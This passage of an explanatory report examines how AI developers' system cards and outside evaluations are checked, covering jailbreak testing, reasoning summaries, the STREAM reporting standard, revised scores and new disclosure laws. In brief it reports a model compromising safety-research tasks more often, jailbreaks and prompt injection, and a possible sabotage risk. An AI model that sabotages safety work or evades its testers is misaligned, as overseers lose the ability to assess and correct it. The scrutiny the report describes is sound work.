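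AISI also could not reliably get summaries of Astra's reasoning through the interface it used. On long simulated hacking tasks, up to 80 per cent of them were missing. Without these summaries, a tester may see everything a model does and still be unable to tell whether it thought the task was real.

The four private firms had better access than an ordinary attacker because they could see where in the safeguards an attempt had failed. OpenAI graded each jailbreak first by how much forbidden behaviour it unlocked and then by how much it damaged the model's abilities. For hacking, it measured the damage with ExploitBench, on which Astra scores 100 per cent without safeguards. That perfect score makes the test useful here, because a lower score under a jailbreak points to the jailbreak or the remaining safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

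The firms have worked with OpenAI on several launches, which helps them learn how its safeguards work. But a firm that hopes to be hired again may hesitate to embarrass its client. The card does not name the firms when it discusses their results, so readers cannot look up their records or ask them about the work.

When a tester's findings appear only in the developer's summary, the developer chooses which details readers see. For Astra, Irregular also published its own report, which breaks down the results by expected difficulty. The card gives only the totals and the result for the hardest group.

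### Testing the model and reviewing the argument

Testers can find behaviour the developer missed, but they usually report only what the model did under certain conditions. A reviewer of the developer's reasoning checks whether the developer's conclusion follows from all the evidence. The reviewer needs the argument, the underlying data and permission to publish objections, but may not need to run the model.

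METR did this in 2025 for Anthropic's report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. It accepted the overall conclusion but doubted some of the evidence and argument. The outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1 agreed with Anthropic's finding on weapons but objected to the small number of experts behind it. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed that weakness, because the scores could be correct even if there were too few experts.

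A reviewer can also miss things that a tester would catch. If a developer's tests all overlook the same flaw, a reviewer may find the argument sound even though the model is dangerous. Review and testing work best together. Neither METR nor a testing firm can block a release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may ask for independent expert opinions, but it treats them as one part of the evidence.

### What the documents leave out

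Most readers are not official reviewers and can check only what the developer publishes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a reporting standard meant to make checking easier for tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

Twenty-three experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies advised on the reporting standard. Its checklist has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. They cover details such as the number of questions, the model version, the human baseline and the result that would have changed the conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a badly designed test could still meet all those that apply.

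Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and all three then settled any disagreements. They invited the companies to object before finalising the grades. All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were expert graders but not neutral judges of whether its criteria are the right ones.

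Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one, but no single report came close to meeting that many. The best-documented test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the best in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19. No report met the other seven. None printed a sample question, fully described how the testers tried to get the model's best performance, or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions.

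Missing details can hide a real change. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which wrote the test, later ran it in the recommended form, in which the model must pick every correct answer and no wrong ones. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. A reader of the o3 report could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but the easier format had probably hidden the improvement.

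Reed and colleagues also added human scores to the six Gemini results that Google DeepMind had published without them. Gemini beat experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But the human scores for the virology test came from its harder format, so that comparison favors Gemini.

STREAM covers individual tests. A related proposal, the audit card, records the circumstances of an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues describe a card that would include the evaluators' computing resources, their access to data and any independent review. An audit card for Astra would put Apollo's three days and AISI's unfinished tests in one place. Evaluation cards similarly present test results in a common format.

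A broader study suggests that poor support for claims is common. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. It rated 38.1 per cent as well supported and 20.1 per cent as unsubstantiated, though unsubstantiated claims may still be true. For safety claims, the figures were 26.3 and 28.1 per cent. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs standard tests on many models. The percentages should not be applied to leading developers' system cards, which were not in the sample and are usually far longer.

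The 95 per cent interval for the main figure, 33.5 to 42.8 per cent, is almost exactly what 412 independent claims would give. But the claims came from only 92 documents, and the share of claims a document supports probably depends on how careful its author was. The real uncertainty is therefore likely to be greater.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research centre Simula, compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest benchmark results depended on private test software, large computing budgets or settings unavailable to the public, so outsiders could not reproduce them. Outsiders could not use the models at all at the time, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both for everyone.

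Simula's most serious complaint is that Anthropic reported Mythos 5's safety declines beneath a reassuring headline. AISI had found the model about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, and it had also become worse at resisting prompt injection and handling self-harm. The complaint is fair if readers see only the summary, though a sevenfold increase could mean a rise from 1 per cent to 7 or from 0.01 per cent to 0.07, which would deserve very different headlines. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than its rivals about contamination and competing models.

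Simula also objects to a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. This matters for outside testing as well as for honesty towards customers. A researcher who got a low score from the public model could not tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had hidden it.

### Which version, and which number

Even a well-supported claim may not apply to the model a reader is using. On March 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but it published a system card only for Thinking. The headline of gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), an AI-written summary of a LessWrong post, overstates this evidence. The missing card shows that OpenAI published no safety results for Pro, but OpenAI may still have tested the model.

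The missing Pro results still matter because Thinking's scores could set a lower bound on Pro's capabilities but could not show that Pro fell below a threshold. OpenAI's rules require a new assessment only if a release might plausibly reach a threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. OpenAI may have concluded that Thinking's safeguards were enough for Pro, but readers needed Pro's results to judge whether they were.

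In September, OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card. It did not test Luna against the Critical threshold for biology because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High threshold. A week later, OpenAI added dots, which are agents that run continuously on Astra. Dots use the same model in a new way, and tests of single tasks may miss problems that build up as an agent keeps running.

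The numbers in a card can also change after release. On September 22, 19 days after the release, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations, because it had misconfigured the tests. The corrected score on the version for clinicians is 64.7. The card no longer shows the old score, but Vellum, a software company, had recorded 63.4 at launch. If the card originally had the same figure, the correction widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from 2.9 points to 4.2. Nothing suggests that the correction was improper, but readers should be able to find its size and direction without a third party's notes.

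On the same day, OpenAI published results from updated versions of several behaviour tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on the Auto-review test was 7.3 per cent, up from 5 per cent in the original version, while Astra's remained zero. Both of Sol's figures are correct for their versions of the test, so anyone quoting one needs to give the version. OpenAI had also removed a chart about models' reasoning on how they are graded, to reduce confusion. OpenAI recorded the removal in the change log, which is good practice, but readers who relied on the chart can no longer find it in the card.

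OpenAI's launch announcement changed faster and with less explanation. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the page. Astra's published hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2 per cent to 2 and back to 4.2 within about a day. Sol's went from 12.2 to 9.4 and back, so Astra's advantage went from nearly threefold to almost fivefold and back. On a mathematics test, Astra's published score stayed at 97.6 per cent, while the score for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 fell from 87.8 to 78 and then rose to 83.

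OpenAI attributed such changes to noise of a few points and to fixes meant to give its best estimate. The changes did not all favour Astra. Sol's score on an internal hacking test rose from 5.5 to 11.5 per cent, and two Anthropic models gained on HealthBench. The changes are therefore strong evidence that small differences in a launch table are unreliable, but only weak evidence of deliberate manipulation. The set-up can affect a score far more than any of these revisions did. On the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, the test's creators measured 99.9 per cent for Astra with a powerful set of tools and 63 per cent with the standard set.

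Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that the Astra card did not state how many items the internal hallucination test contained. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a change from 4.2 to 2 per cent is noise. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wants companies to explain what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

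### What the law requires

System cards began as voluntary documents, but some statements in them now have legal consequences. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with California's law and the EU's code of practice. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. The $20 billion cyberattack that was too small to meet the company's own definition of severe harm would easily meet this threshold.

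California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. With each new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove sensitive details, but must explain the removal and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and who may have seen evidence that the public has not.

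SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large.

That exemption probably protects most judgements that safeguards are "sufficient", since a court would have to find the judgement unreasonable or dishonest before penalising the developer. A developer that invented a test result or claimed to have followed a procedure it had skipped would be easier to penalise. Wrong scores for health advice or hallucinations would normally fall outside this ban because they do not concern catastrophic risk, though ordinary consumer law might cover them.

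New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, it imposes similar duties on developers from January 1, 2027, and requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In the EU, the AI Act imposes the binding duties, and the code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with them. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter must send a Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before it puts a model with systemic risk on the market. In the report, the developer must justify the claim that the remaining risks are acceptable. The code also generally calls for independent outside evaluation, except when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.

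The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. It can fine them for breaching the Act's duties and for giving incorrect or misleading answers to its requests for information. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no separate fine for a misleading sentence in a public system card, but such a sentence could prompt the Commission to ask for the evidence behind it.

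The code also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set capability levels for it, as it has for hacking. It argues that monitoring a model in use may work better than testing it before release.

OpenAI says that it documents a justification for the risks it accepts, including foreseeable conditions under which it might no longer hold. None of the three public reports from 2025 met STREAM's similar criterion. For its most capable models, OpenAI also decides at least every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. But the code requires developers to give the full report to the AI Office, not to the public. A regulator may therefore be able to read which conditions would lead OpenAI to reconsider a model's risks, while the model's users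 cannot.
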